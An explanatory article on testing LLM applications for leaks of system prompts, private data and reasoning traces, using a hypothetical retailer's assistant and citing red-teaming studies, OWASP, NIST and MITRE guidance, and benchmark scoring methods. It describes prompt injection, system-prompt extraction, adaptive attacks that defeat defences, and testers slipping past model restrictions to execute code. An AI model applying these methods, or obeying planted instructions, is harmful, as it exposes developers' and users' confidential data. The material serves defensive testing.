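# Security testing of language model interfaces for leaked information and exposed reasoning

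## What a language model application shows and what it withholds

Security testing of language model interfaces checks whether a product that runs on a language model reveals information in its output that someone meant to withhold. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short fragment of text. Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the largest models and sell access to them over the internet. Developers use that access to build products such as help desks and coding assistants. These products can leak a secret by including it in their normal text output, even when their servers, databases and encryption all work as designed.

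A language model application is the whole product, including the model and the developer's instructions, data sources, tools and user interface. A model's training does not cover one shop's stock or yesterday's order, so the application has to supply such facts for each response. The context is the text the model receives for one response. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual ingredients: system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. The user typed only some of this. Hidden context is whatever the developer does not intend the user to see. Its most familiar part is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

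### One request to a customer-service assistant

A hypothetical kitchen appliance retailer has an assistant on its website. A shopper logs in, writes that the dishwasher she bought five weeks ago is leaking, and asks whether she can return it. The application looks up her account, searches the retailer's policy documents for passages about returns, and puts both into the model's context along with the system prompt and the description of a tool that issues refunds. The model then writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), the text in which it works towards an answer, followed by the answer itself.

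| Step | Content in the example | Open to the shopper | Withheld from her |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules on tone and scope; permission to offer up to 15% off to a customer who threatens to leave | The fact that she is dealing with an automated assistant | The instructions, above all the 15% ceiling |
| Customer record | Her name, address and orders; a staff note on two earlier refund disputes | Her own details and orders | The staff note, and every other customer's record |
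| Retrieved policy document | The public 30-day return rule; an internal paragraph that lets staff take back faulty goods for 45 days | The public rule | The internal paragraph |
| Tool description | The refund tool, its inputs, and the sum above which a person must approve | The fact that the assistant can refund her | The inputs and the sum |
| Reasoning trace | The model's weighing of the dates, the 45-day paragraph and the staff note | Nothing, or a summary | The trace itself |
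| Answer | An offer to collect the machine and refund her | All of it | Nothing |

The retailer decides which information belongs in each of the last two columns, but the law may divide it differently. In the European Union, the shopper could probably obtain the staff note through a formal request for her personal data, even though the retailer does not want the assistant to read it to her.

How well a passage in the context is protected depends partly on how it got there. The application might fetch the customer record with the shopper's own login, so the database returns only her data. Or it might use a service account, a single login it uses for all users. In its developer documentation, OpenAI suggests giving such an account read-only permissions, which stops the assistant from overwriting records but not from reading the wrong one.

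Policy documents raise a different problem. Many applications split documents into chunks and retrieve those closest in meaning to the user's question. The chunks can lose the access permissions of the original document, and OpenAI tells developers to plan as though every user of the assistant can reach every chunk in the database. The retailer's 45-day paragraph may have come from a folder that only staff could open, but its chunk may not record that restriction.

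When a developer connects an outside tool server to OpenAI's interface, the interface fetches the list of tools with their descriptions and keeps it in the context. It also adds the result of each tool call to the context. But OpenAI does not store the server's access token or repeat it in the response, so the developer has to send the token again with every request.

### One stream of text

The model receives the system prompt, the record, the policy text and the shopper's question as a single sequence of tokens, which does not include the table's columns. The markers that show where one passage stops and the next begins are also tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

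David C writes about prompt injection, text that gets a model to follow instructions its operator did not authorise. For example, a job applicant might hide an order to approve the application in a CV that a model will screen. David C compares language models with databases. A program can send a database its command and the user's input separately, and the database engine will then never treat the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can label a passage as outside material, and providers can train models to give priority to the developer's instructions. Both measures make prompt injection less likely, but neither guarantees that a model won't follow instructions in the outside material.

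The same gap matters for secrecy. If the retailer adds a line to the system prompt forbidding any mention of the 15% ceiling, the model receives it as more text in the same stream. The shopper's browser never receives the system prompt, but the model can repeat any part of it in an answer, and often only the model's training to follow such instructions prevents that. A developer can also add a filter outside the model, and OpenAI documents filters that inspect or redact an answer before it leaves the system. A filter that looks for the exact wording of the instruction will miss a paraphrase.

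OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and should keep credentials out of it. Nayan and colleagues assume in their threat model that the target model may leak, and do not rely on it to keep the prompt confidential. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The retailer's assistant, when answering the shopper, could then reach only what she could reach herself, which would keep other customers' records safe whatever the model wrote.

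The discount ceiling is harder to protect, because the model needs it to negotiate. The retailer could move the decision into ordinary code that returns one approved offer at a time, or accept that the number will eventually leak.

### Three kinds of leak

A leak of hidden context harms the developer first. Once the 15% ceiling is public, shoppers who have read about it will threaten to leave. Nayan and colleagues add that exposed instructions can reveal how a product works, weaken its safety controls and help an attacker plan the next attempt. They define system prompt leakage as the unauthorised reconstruction of the prompt from the model's outputs. The reconstruction may be word for word, nearly so, or equivalent in meaning, and it may draw on several responses. A reply containing "could go as high as fifteen per cent" is therefore a leak, even if no sentence of the system prompt appears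 in the conversation.

A leak of personal or confidential data harms the person or business that the data describes, such as the shopper in the example, whose address appears in a stranger's conversation. The data may come from the context or from the model's training text, parts of which a model can sometimes reproduce. Nayan and colleagues treat privacy leakage and system prompt extraction as separate objectives, and warn that success at one does not establish success at another. An assistant that withholds its instructions may still reveal addresses. *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey of 94 studies by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), points out that retrieval and tools increase the exposure, since a malicious user can ask questions that target the private documents available to the assistant.

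The provider has the most to lose commercially when reasoning traces leak, because a competitor can train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation, and so acquire some of an ability that was expensive to develop. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), traces also often hold far denser and more sensitive material than the final answer, including tool outputs, user data and secrets from the context. The trace in the dishwasher case contains the model's reasoning about the staff note and the 45-day paragraph, so publishing it would also harm the shopper and the retailer.

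### How providers deliver the reasoning

Open Responses' *Specification*, an open standard for software that works with models from several providers, has separate optional fields for the raw reasoning trace, a summary of the reasoning, and an encrypted version. Providers may use any combination of the three.

Commercial models once returned their full reasoning more often than they do now. Amazon Web Services, which resells Anthropic's Claude models, reports in *Differences in thinking across model versions* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Developers who run a model with public weights on their own machines can still read everything it generates, since no provider controls what they see.

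A reasoning summary is a shortened account of the trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's developer documentation, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw trace. Recent Claude models leave out the summary unless the developer asks for it, but the developer pays for the full trace either way. The hidden reasoning can be most of what the model writes. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), a request for a joke produced 148 tokens of output, of which 128 were reasoning that the developer could not read. A developer who receives a summary then chooses whether to show it to the user, so the retailer's shopper may see a line about checking her purchase date, or nothing.

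The encrypted reasoning block is the least intuitive of the three forms. The provider encrypts the full reasoning trace and returns it to the developer, who cannot read it. The developer stores the block and sends it back with the next request. The provider then decrypts it and puts the reasoning back into the context. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use this design.

Its main purpose is continuity, which matters most when a model uses tools. Suppose the model calls a tool to refund the shopper and then stops. The retailer's software carries out the refund and reports the result in a new request. Without the earlier trace, the model would have to continue from a record of the call that omits its reasons for making it. Anthropic therefore requires developers to return the blocks unaltered during tool use. Google's *Thought signatures* sets a similar rule for the Gemini 3 models, which reject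 a request if the block is missing after a tool call. In ordinary conversation, Google only recommends returning it and warns that quality may fall otherwise. The measured benefit is modest. OpenAI reports an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, when the reasoning carried over.

A provider could carry reasoning between requests without encryption by keeping the trace on its own servers and giving the developer a reference number, and OpenAI offers this option too. Some organisations, however, may not let a supplier store their data. For them OpenAI offers zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes as a promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Encrypted blocks let the company keep that promise and still carry the reasoning forward. It decrypts the block in memory, generates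 the next response, discards the text and returns any new reasoning in encrypted form.

According to Panfilov and colleagues, encryption also keeps the trace from competitors, and an authentication code in the block lets the provider detect tampering, so a customer cannot rewrite the reasoning to steer the model. They found a weakness that exposed the contents of such blocks. On its newer models, Anthropic checks that a returned block still follows the same conversation. For some of these models, it accepts a block only from the account that produced it or a linked account.

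A provider can return encrypted blocks and still store customer data. Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Those models also return encrypted blocks. The privacy argument for the design therefore doesn't apply to their users, but the design still offers continuity, confidentiality and the convenience of not having to manage stored sessions.

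### Leaks with and without an adversary

Some leaks result from deliberate attacks. Nayan and colleagues consider an outside attacker with no special access, who sends messages and uses each reply to adjust the next one. The attacker may ask innocent questions in between. An attacker may also act indirectly, by planting text in a document that the application will later retrieve.

Other leaks can happen without an attacker. Anthropic warns that when a developer has switched off the reasoning step in its Claude Opus 5 model, the model can occasionally write a tool call as plain text or include internal tags in the visible answer. The shopper could ask about her dishwasher and see the refund tool's name and inputs in the reply. An assistant can also reveal internal text while trying to be helpful. When explaining why a five-week-old machine still qualifies for return, it may well quote the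 45-day paragraph, and the shopper would have no idea that the paragraph was internal. Encrypted blocks can also lead to leaks because developers cannot inspect the text inside them. Panfilov and colleagues found that developers often publish session logs without knowing what the blocks in them contain.

Deliberate extraction and accidental disclosure call for different defences. AdvGuard, the detector that Nayan and colleagues built, examines only incoming messages, looking for signs of an attempt to extract the system prompt. Anthropic's interface may similarly refuse a request that tries to draw the model's reasoning into the answer. Neither measure would react to an ordinary question about a leaking dishwasher, so catching an accidental disclosure requires checking what the application sends out.

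## How testing an application's behaviour differs from testing its infrastructure

Companies have long paid specialists, called penetration testers, to break into their systems and report how they did it. These testers look for exploitable faults in servers, networks, databases, accounts and access controls, which is infrastructure testing. Interface testing examines what an application discloses or does in response to the inputs it accepts. For example, an interface tester might ask the retailer's assistant about a leaking dishwasher to see whether it quotes the 45-day paragraph, which infrastructure testing would not normally involve. Red teaming means acting as an adversary and deliberately trying to make a system fail, and it can include either kind of testing or both.

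### The two kinds of test compared

| | Infrastructure testing | Interface testing |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | Servers, networks, databases, accounts and access controls | The running application's answers, tool calls and other output |
| Access the tester needs | Network access, test accounts with different permissions, often source code or configuration files | An ordinary user's account, and ideally a copy of the hidden context |
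| What counts as a fault | A breach of a technical rule | Output of something the developer meant to withhold |
| Whether a finding repeats | Usually, under the same conditions | Some of the time |
| How the developer fixes it | Corrected code, a software update or narrower permissions | New instructions, a filter, another model, or less information in the context |
| How the tester checks the fix | The original attempt, again | Many attempts with variations, plus ordinary questions |

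An outsider needs very little access to attack the interface. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the ability to send messages to a model and read its replies "query access", and lists prompt extraction among the attacks that rely on it. A tester should also have a copy of the system prompt, because without one she cannot tell whether the assistant has recited its real instructions or invented plausible ones. OWASP AI Exchange, in *AI security testing*, advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live application. They should also send their messages through the application rather than straight to the model, so that the test includes the application's filters.

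An application's answers are harder to judge than infrastructure faults, which usually break a written rule. If one customer can open another customer's order, that is clearly a fault. But the 30-day rule and the 45-day paragraph are both about returns, so the tester depends on the retailer to say which one is secret. Even once the tester knows, the harm from a leak varies. Under OWASP AI Exchange's procedure, an application fails if the harm is unacceptable given the likelihood of the attack, and a quick response to an alarm can count in its favour. Two retailers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same leaked paragraph.

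Infrastructure findings are also easier to reproduce than findings about an application's behaviour. Drawing on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues observe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that ordinary security vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, while a model's failures are probabilistic. Most applications let the model choose partly at random among likely next tokens, so the same question can produce a leak on one attempt and a clean answer on the next. Infrastructure faults are only occasionally intermittent, for example when they depend on two requests arriving at the same moment.

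A single response that leaks nothing is weak evidence that an application is secure. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report how often an attack succeeded instead of a single pass or fail. It also asks them to test long conversations separately, because an application that resists an attack in one message may still fail after ten.

### Faults that only one of the tests finds

Suppose the retailer commissions both tests. The penetration tester finds that any logged-in shopper can open a stranger's order, because the order page does not check whose order it is showing. She also finds a backup of old chat transcripts in online storage with no password. An interface tester who only talks to the assistant would find neither fault, because the assistant doesn't serve the order page or store the backup.

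The interface tester poses as a shopper with a five-week-old dishwasher and asks why she still qualifies for a return. In three conversations out of twenty, the assistant quotes the internal 45-day paragraph. In another, it hints that a discount "could go as high as fifteen per cent". The penetration tester's results would not show these leaks, because the shopper used her own login, the database returned her own record, the connection was encrypted, and the server delivered exactly the text the model wrote.

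Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an infrastructure fault in a real video-processing application that used generative AI. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common tool for handling video. That version had a known flaw that allowed an uploaded file to make the server contact internal systems. Testers could not have found the flaw by conversing with the model. The remedy was ordinary security work, updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the rest of the network.

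They also cite a leak of conversations that originated outside the model. Researchers had shown that an eavesdropper could reconstruct a chatbot's encrypted answers from the lengths of the tokens, which were visible in the traffic. Someone testing the interface would have seen nothing wrong with the answers, and only a change in how the service transmitted them could fix the leak.

### Why behaviour has no patch

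A patch is a change to code that removes a fault. After a programmer patches the retailer's order page by adding the missing check, the tester can request the stranger's order again and confirm that the page no longer shows it. The fix will hold until somebody changes the code. When the assistant quotes the 45-day paragraph, the retailer has no equivalent line of code to correct. That behaviour comes from the billions of numbers that make up the model and from a context that differs in every conversation. The retailer usually rents the model from a provider.

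The retailer can add an instruction, install a filter or switch to a model that follows instructions more reliably. These measures may reduce leaks from three in twenty conversations to one in a thousand, but the tester cannot show that the rate is zero. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, told ReversingLabs that each mitigation for prompt injection likewise lowers an attack's chance of success without eliminating it.

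NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database mistakes a user's input for a command. The comparison describes the cause the two attacks share. David C rejects it in the title of his article, mainly because databases have a fix for the problem and language models do not, which is compatible with NIST's point.

When no patch exists, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles, in which a red team attacks the system, developers reduce the weaknesses it found, and the red team attacks again. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 models. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth, because the team does not expect to remove every weakness. A fix can also introduce a new fault. For example, if the retailer forbids the assistant to discuss internal return rules, the assistant may also stop explaining the public rules. OWASP AI Exchange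 therefore asks testers to check ordinary requests as well as hostile ones.

A good result can also expire without anyone touching the fix. NIST notes that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at one moment, and that the result may change when new attacks appear or the model's abilities improve. For the retailer, several routine changes could undo an earlier pass:

- **A new model version** might explain its decisions more fully, and so quote the policy documents more often.
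- **A new line in the system prompt** asking the assistant to justify every refusal could have the same effect.
- **A new stock-checking tool** might return the wholesale price along with the number of machines in the warehouse, which puts a secret into the context that did not exist when the tester did her work.

The last change may not be the retailer's, since the supplier of an outside tool can rewrite the tool's description while the retailer's code stays the same.

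Infrastructure test results also go out of date. A component that passed last year may fail today because someone has since published a flaw in it, as happened with FFmpeg. But the retailer can keep a list of its components and look up the known flaws in each version. It can't look up how a new model will behave with its system prompt, so the tester has to run the test again.

Taking the secret out of the context is the one remedy that comes close to a patch. If ordinary code decides whether a return is allowed and passes the model only the word "eligible", the model has no 45-day paragraph to quote. A tester can confirm this by reading what the application sends to the model, without counting leaks over hundreds of conversations. The model might still guess that some unpublished rule exists.

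### Where the two overlap

That remedy starts with a finding about behaviour and ends in a change to the application's code. Many interface findings follow the same path, so it is hard to argue that the two kinds of testing are separate disciplines. Access control is the clearest case. Suppose the assistant fetches customer records through a service account that can read all of them, and a shopper asks it to look up her neighbour. The model declines in most conversations but gives the neighbour's address in a few. An interface tester would report a rare leak, while an infrastructure tester would report that the account has far too much access and would need only one query to prove it.

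The second report is more useful because it shows the retailer that it can fetch records with the shopper's own login, instead of potentially spending weeks training the assistant to decline more often. OWASP AI Exchange similarly advises testing document search without the model, by querying the search index as users with different permissions. If the index returns a passage that the user may not read, the system fails even if the model doesn't use the passage, because "the data has already left the trust boundary".

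Much the same is true of tool permissions. If the refund tool's approval limit appears only in its description, only the model enforces it, and a shopper may be able to prompt the model into exceeding it. OWASP AI Exchange therefore advises testers to send requests directly to the layer that is supposed to enforce such limits. The interface test still matters because it shows what shoppers can get the assistant to attempt.

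Logging also needs both kinds of testing. To notice a leak, a developer has to keep records of what the assistant did, and OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* suggests that these may include tool calls, changes to the assistant's memory and, where available, its reasoning. Such a log may hold everything the assistant withheld from the shopper. An interface tester can check whether an attempted extraction shows up in the log, but an infrastructure tester also has to check who can read the log, how long the retailer keeps it, and whether the assistant can alter it.

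An attacker can extract a system prompt through prompt injection or by reading it from a configuration file. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both methods. Testing only the chat window checks for prompt injection but not for an exposed configuration file.

The methods differ, but a tester who knows only one will misjudge many leaks. OWASP AI Exchange says that teams testing AI agents need expertise in both machine learning and offensive security, and that many failures of document search come from faulty configuration, which testers who only send prompts will miss. The distinction between behaviour and infrastructure is clearest for leaks like the 15% ceiling, where the assistant is allowed to access the number, every access control works, and the fault lies entirely in what the model writes.

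### What practitioners report

Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, similarly warn from experience that testing a model alone misses faults in the system around it, and that testing which overlooks the model misses the new risks it brings. Their sample leaned towards finished products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that applications and features made up 45% of what the team tested, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%. The team advises developers to assume that if a model receives private information along with untrusted input, the private information can leak.

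*Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (BlueHat India, 2024), an earlier talk by the same team, put more weight on conventional faults. According to its abstract, prompt injection "gets all the attention", but traditional security failures still came first. One example was credentials in the source code of a Copilot product. In another, testers got past a model's restrictions and then reached the infrastructure by using the model's code-running tool to execute their own code.

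The paper provides valuable evidence about how faults arise but weak evidence about how common they are, because it presents eight lessons and five case studies without counting leaks by cause. The team also tested Microsoft's own products, with access that outsiders rarely have, and chose its cases to illustrate the lessons.

Later work has paid more attention to tools and to agents, applications in which the model takes several steps by itself. The *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), by the security consultancy Intrinsec, found that tool abuse and software supply chain attacks had the most public reports. Its counts combine research demonstrations with real incidents, so they partly reflect what researchers like to study. It also lists leaks through logs, transcripts, analytics and poor retention controls among the main threats, and the retailer's unprotected backup would belong in that category.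 The OWASP AI Exchange now has separate testing advice for agents and for document search, and asks testers to name the parts of a system they did not test. For example, if nobody examined how supplier manuals enter the retailer's document store, the report should list that as a finding.

Government guidance has begun to make the same division. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers output testing and component testing as separate topics within one approach.

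### What public guidance asks testers to cover

The best-known list of risks is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and OWASP (2026) published its latest edition on 3 August 2026. Two of the ten categories deal directly with leaks. Sensitive information disclosure ranks second, behind prompt injection, and hidden context exposure ranks eighth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, hidden context exposure replaces the 2025 category of system prompt leakage and extends it to any hidden operational context.

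The change matters for the retailer because its 45-day paragraph came from a policy document and its refund limit from a tool description, and neither fitted the old name well. The security training company SecureFlag includes both kinds of text in its explanation of the new category. It says exposure becomes a security problem when the text contains or reveals something that materially helps an attacker, such as secrets or policy logic. By that standard, exposing the 15% ceiling would be a security problem, but exposing the instruction to be polite would not.

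The Top 10 describes risks, with attack scenarios and remedies, but does not set out a test procedure. A tester could therefore ask the assistant once for its instructions, receive a refusal, and mark hidden context exposure as tested while learning little about whether the instructions can be extracted.

OWASP's tests are in a different document. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has 32 of them, in four groups: application, model, infrastructure and data. SecureLayer7, a security company, describes the guide as a testing methodology and contrasts it with lists of vulnerabilities. The tests most relevant to leaks are spread over three of the groups:

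| Group | Tests that bear on leaks |
|---|---|
| Application | Sensitive data leak; input leakage; prompt disclosure |
| Data | Training data exposure; runtime exfiltration (data leaving the system while it runs) |
| Infrastructure | Plugin boundary violations |

The guide came out in November 2025, before the Top 10 adopted its broader category, and the guide's test still uses the narrower name "prompt disclosure". None of the 32 titles mentions reasoning traces.

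OWASP AI Exchange also specifies a test in more detail than most public guidance does. Its procedure for prompt injection runs from choosing and adapting the inputs to judging the harm and repeating the test later. Where possible, testers pair each input with a way of detecting success, so that software can run the whole set. The procedure covers the disclosure of sensitive data only as one possible result of an injection, so it misses accidental leaks, such as one triggered by a shopper's ordinary question about her dishwasher.

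NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is a taxonomy of attacks, offered as voluntary guidance to give the field a common terminology. It classifies attacks by the attacker's aim and the access required. Leaks, which can expose training data, system prompts, retrieved documents and details of the model, fall mainly under privacy compromise. NIST lists benchmarks and open-source testing tools but does not prescribe a test or a passing score. It also cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve, which is a good reason to distrust a short test that finds no problems.

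The entry on system prompts is in *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *ATLAS* groups techniques by what an adversary is trying to do, from reconnaissance to causing damage, and labels them by maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Its entry *LLM Data Leakage* lists three possible origins for leaked information: training data, connected data sources and other users of the same model. *Discover LLM System Information* covers the full system prompt as well as special characters and keywords that reveal what the application can do. These entries describe an adversary's actions, which helps a tester decide what to look for, but she still has to design the test herself.

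In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a student project at the University of Washington, Jannawar points out that SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two general security standards that companies often use to reassure customers, do not cover system prompt leakage or other faults specific to language models. Both standards do cover access control, so an audit might well catch the excessive permissions on the retailer's service account. But the retailer could hold both certificates without ever having tested how its assistant responds to questions.

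## How leak tests are built and scored

To test a retailer's assistant for leaks, a tester has to decide what counts as a secret, what she may try, how often to try it, and what counts as a leak. If she reports that the assistant leaked in three of twenty conversations, another tester who made different choices could report a different number for the same assistant.

### A test built around a planted secret

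*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tests whether 363 models available through the online gateway OpenRouter would reveal a secret in their system prompt. The test design starts with a threat model, a description of what must stay secret and from whom. The defender is a developer who puts a secret in the system prompt and expects the model to protect it. The attacker is a user who can send any message and react to refusals, but cannot see the model's internals or the test records.

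A real application needs a longer statement, because one person may be allowed to see a fact that another may not. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for systems in which several models cooperate, lists the sensitive fields in each task and marks the few that the task requires. The median task has 29 sensitive fields and needs 3 of them. Two experts separately rated every field, and a field went on the allowed list only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. In the dishwasher case, the list would include the shopper's address, because someone has to collect the machine, but not the staff note.

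The tester next plants a secret, a unique marker that is easy to recognise if it leaks. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used a random string of 16 letters and digits and instructed each model to protect it. No model could guess such a string, so if it appears in a reply, it must have come from the system prompt. The retailer could put different markers in test copies of its system prompt, policy documents and tool descriptions to see which ones leak.

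A model might reveal a meaningless random string more readily than a customer's card number. El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore planted three kinds of data: unique markers, fake identifiers in a valid format, and facts in ordinary sentences.

The tester must also keep the secret out of her own messages, since a model that repeats a message would otherwise appear to leak. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used an AI agent, steered by a researcher, as the attacker. Their software replaced the secret in each reply with a placeholder before the agent saw the reply. The agent could detect a successful attack but could not carry the secret into another conversation.

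The design should also fix how many turns and attempts the tester gets. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues were less strict about this. They allowed conversations of several turns, and once a model had leaked they moved on to those that had not, so resistant models faced more attempts than weak ones. This is a sensible way to search for weaknesses, but it can't show how quickly one model leaks compared with another.

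The researchers froze the list of models before the run so that nobody could add an easy target later. Their software logged every message and reply, and recorded failed connections as errors. The researchers set aside 17 models that they could not test with text and did not count them as secure.

They scored only the model's replies, but most applications have other outputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven channels: the final answer, messages between models, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files. The retailer's assistant might leave the staff note out of its answer to the shopper but send it to a courier company in a tool call. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) proposes measuring each channel with the same protocol, so testers can compare systems with different designs.

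The last step is to retest every channel after a fix. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants marked credentials in a fresh copy of an AI agent's workspace and searches nine output channels for them. On one platform, the agent sent notifications as free text and could leave a credential out. A hardened version used a form with required fields, and some models filled in the credential, a leak that retesting only the old free-text channel would have missed. On tasks that tested for data crossing a boundary, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 14.4% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 32.2% to 41.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

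### People, fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set is a stored list of messages. It takes little effort to run and repeat, so it is useful for checking whether a new model version has brought back an old fault. A low score reveals a weakness, but NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out that developers can patch or train a model against published prompts, so a perfect score does not show that the model is secure.

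Human testers can find faults that nobody has listed. According to NVIDIA, human testing aims to explore what a model can be made to do, rather than measure how often it happens. It is also expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven specialists worked 144 hours in total for about US$20,000 and submitted 2,894 prompt injection attempts. Of these, 386 succeeded, at a cost of roughly $52 per success. *IH-Challenge* (2026) used 127 remote workers, paid bounties, and asked them to refine their attempts in response to the model's replies.

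An adaptive attacker model refines its attacks automatically, using each reply to write the next message. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran one against planted secrets for hundreds of rounds, with more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations.

A defence that stops stored attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to produce content it should refuse). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stored attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

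*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap, with adaptive success rates of up to 50%. Its researchers ran the stored attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose because they were vulnerable. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. Such a test does not measure accidental leaks, which testers still need to look for by asking the model ordinary questions.

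### What open tools automate

garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA, has more than 190 probes, which send inputs to a model or application, and a range of detectors, which score the outputs. One of its probes, according to garak's *sysprompt extraction* documentation, takes system prompts from public datasets, gives them to the model under test, and then sends stored attack messages. Since these are other people's prompts, the result describes the model and says little about the retailer's assistant, which has its own instructions and filters. To score the retailer's assistant in the same way, the tester would have to give the detector the real system prompt for comparison.

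PyRIT, an open-source framework from Microsoft, provides prompt datasets, tools that rewrite prompts, strategies for multi-turn conversations, and scorers. Testers combine these parts into their own tests.

In other tools, one model writes the attacks, the target model answers them, and a third model grades whether each attack succeeded. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* demonstrates one of these tools, promptfoo, on a deliberately vulnerable chatbot. Promptfoo reported that 93.33% of the tests passed. NVISO's consultant then checked the answers by hand and found one failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. Those percentages fit a run of only 15 tests, where one answer changes the pass rate by almost seven points.

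With any of these tools, the retailer still has to specify what is secret.

### Scoring the same leak by different rules

Suppose the retailer's system prompt contains the instruction "Offer up to 15% off to a customer who threatens to leave." In one conversation, the assistant leaks this instruction by writing, "If you're thinking of going elsewhere, I could go as high as fifteen per cent off." In another, a shopper asks about a rumour, and the assistant replies, "No, we don't offer up to 50% off to a customer who threatens to leave," which doesn't reveal the 15% limit.

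An exact match rule checks whether the reply contains the secret verbatim. Word overlap measures how much of the secret's wording appears in the reply. A common version, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the secret and the reply, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the secret. To score similarity of meaning, a program turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A judge model labels the reply as containing a leak or not.

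| Rule | "…as high as fifteen per cent off" | "No, we don't offer up to 50% off…" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, or a search for a marker planted beside the instruction | Misses the leak | Correctly finds no leak |
| Word overlap, counting scores above 0.9 | 1 of 12 words, 0.08: misses the leak | 11 of 12 words, 0.92: false alarm |
| Similarity of meaning, counting scores above 0.7 | 0.65, say: misses the leak | 0.85, say: false alarm |
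| Judge model, asked whether the reply reveals the discount ceiling | Should find the leak | Should find no leak |

The similarity scores are invented because real ones depend on the program used. The word overlap scores are exact, and both lead to the wrong verdict. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would change neither verdict. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for factual questions, documents the same two kinds of disagreement. Word overlap missed paraphrases that a judge model accepted, and it credited answers with similar wording but a wrong fact.

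The judge does best here only because it is asked a question that suits the secret. *PSM* (2025) requires the judge to give a score of 0 if the extracted text does not fully preserve the meaning of the original system prompt. Under that instruction, the reply about fifteen per cent would probably be scored as no leak, because it reveals only one line of a longer prompt. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) advises researchers to tell a judge what they mean by similarity, especially when comparing different judges.

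Even exact match, the simplest rule, has more than one definition. Nayan and colleagues count an exact match only when the attacker's reconstruction is identical to the system prompt, and call it a "substring match" when the prompt appears inside a longer text. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues count an exact match when the secret appears anywhere in a reply. The choice of definition can affect the measured leakage. With their detector in place, Nayan and colleagues measured leakage of at most 1% by exact match and up to 9% by substring match.

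### False alarms and missed leaks

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared their detection methods on 1,000 labelled passages. Searching for planted markers produced no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised this to 18%. A judge model found 92.6% but wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean passages.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more leaks. On a smaller set of passages, the lowest threshold tested gave false alarms on 12.4% of clean passages and missed 2.8% of leaks, while the highest gave false alarms on 1.2% and missed 21.3%. A retailer that checks every alarm by hand can tolerate the false alarms from the lower threshold.

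False alarms matter most when leaks are rare. If 100 answers out of 10,000 contain a leak, a judge with the error rates above would find about 93 of them and raise about 614 false alarms. Although its error rates look low, only 13% of its alarms would be correct.

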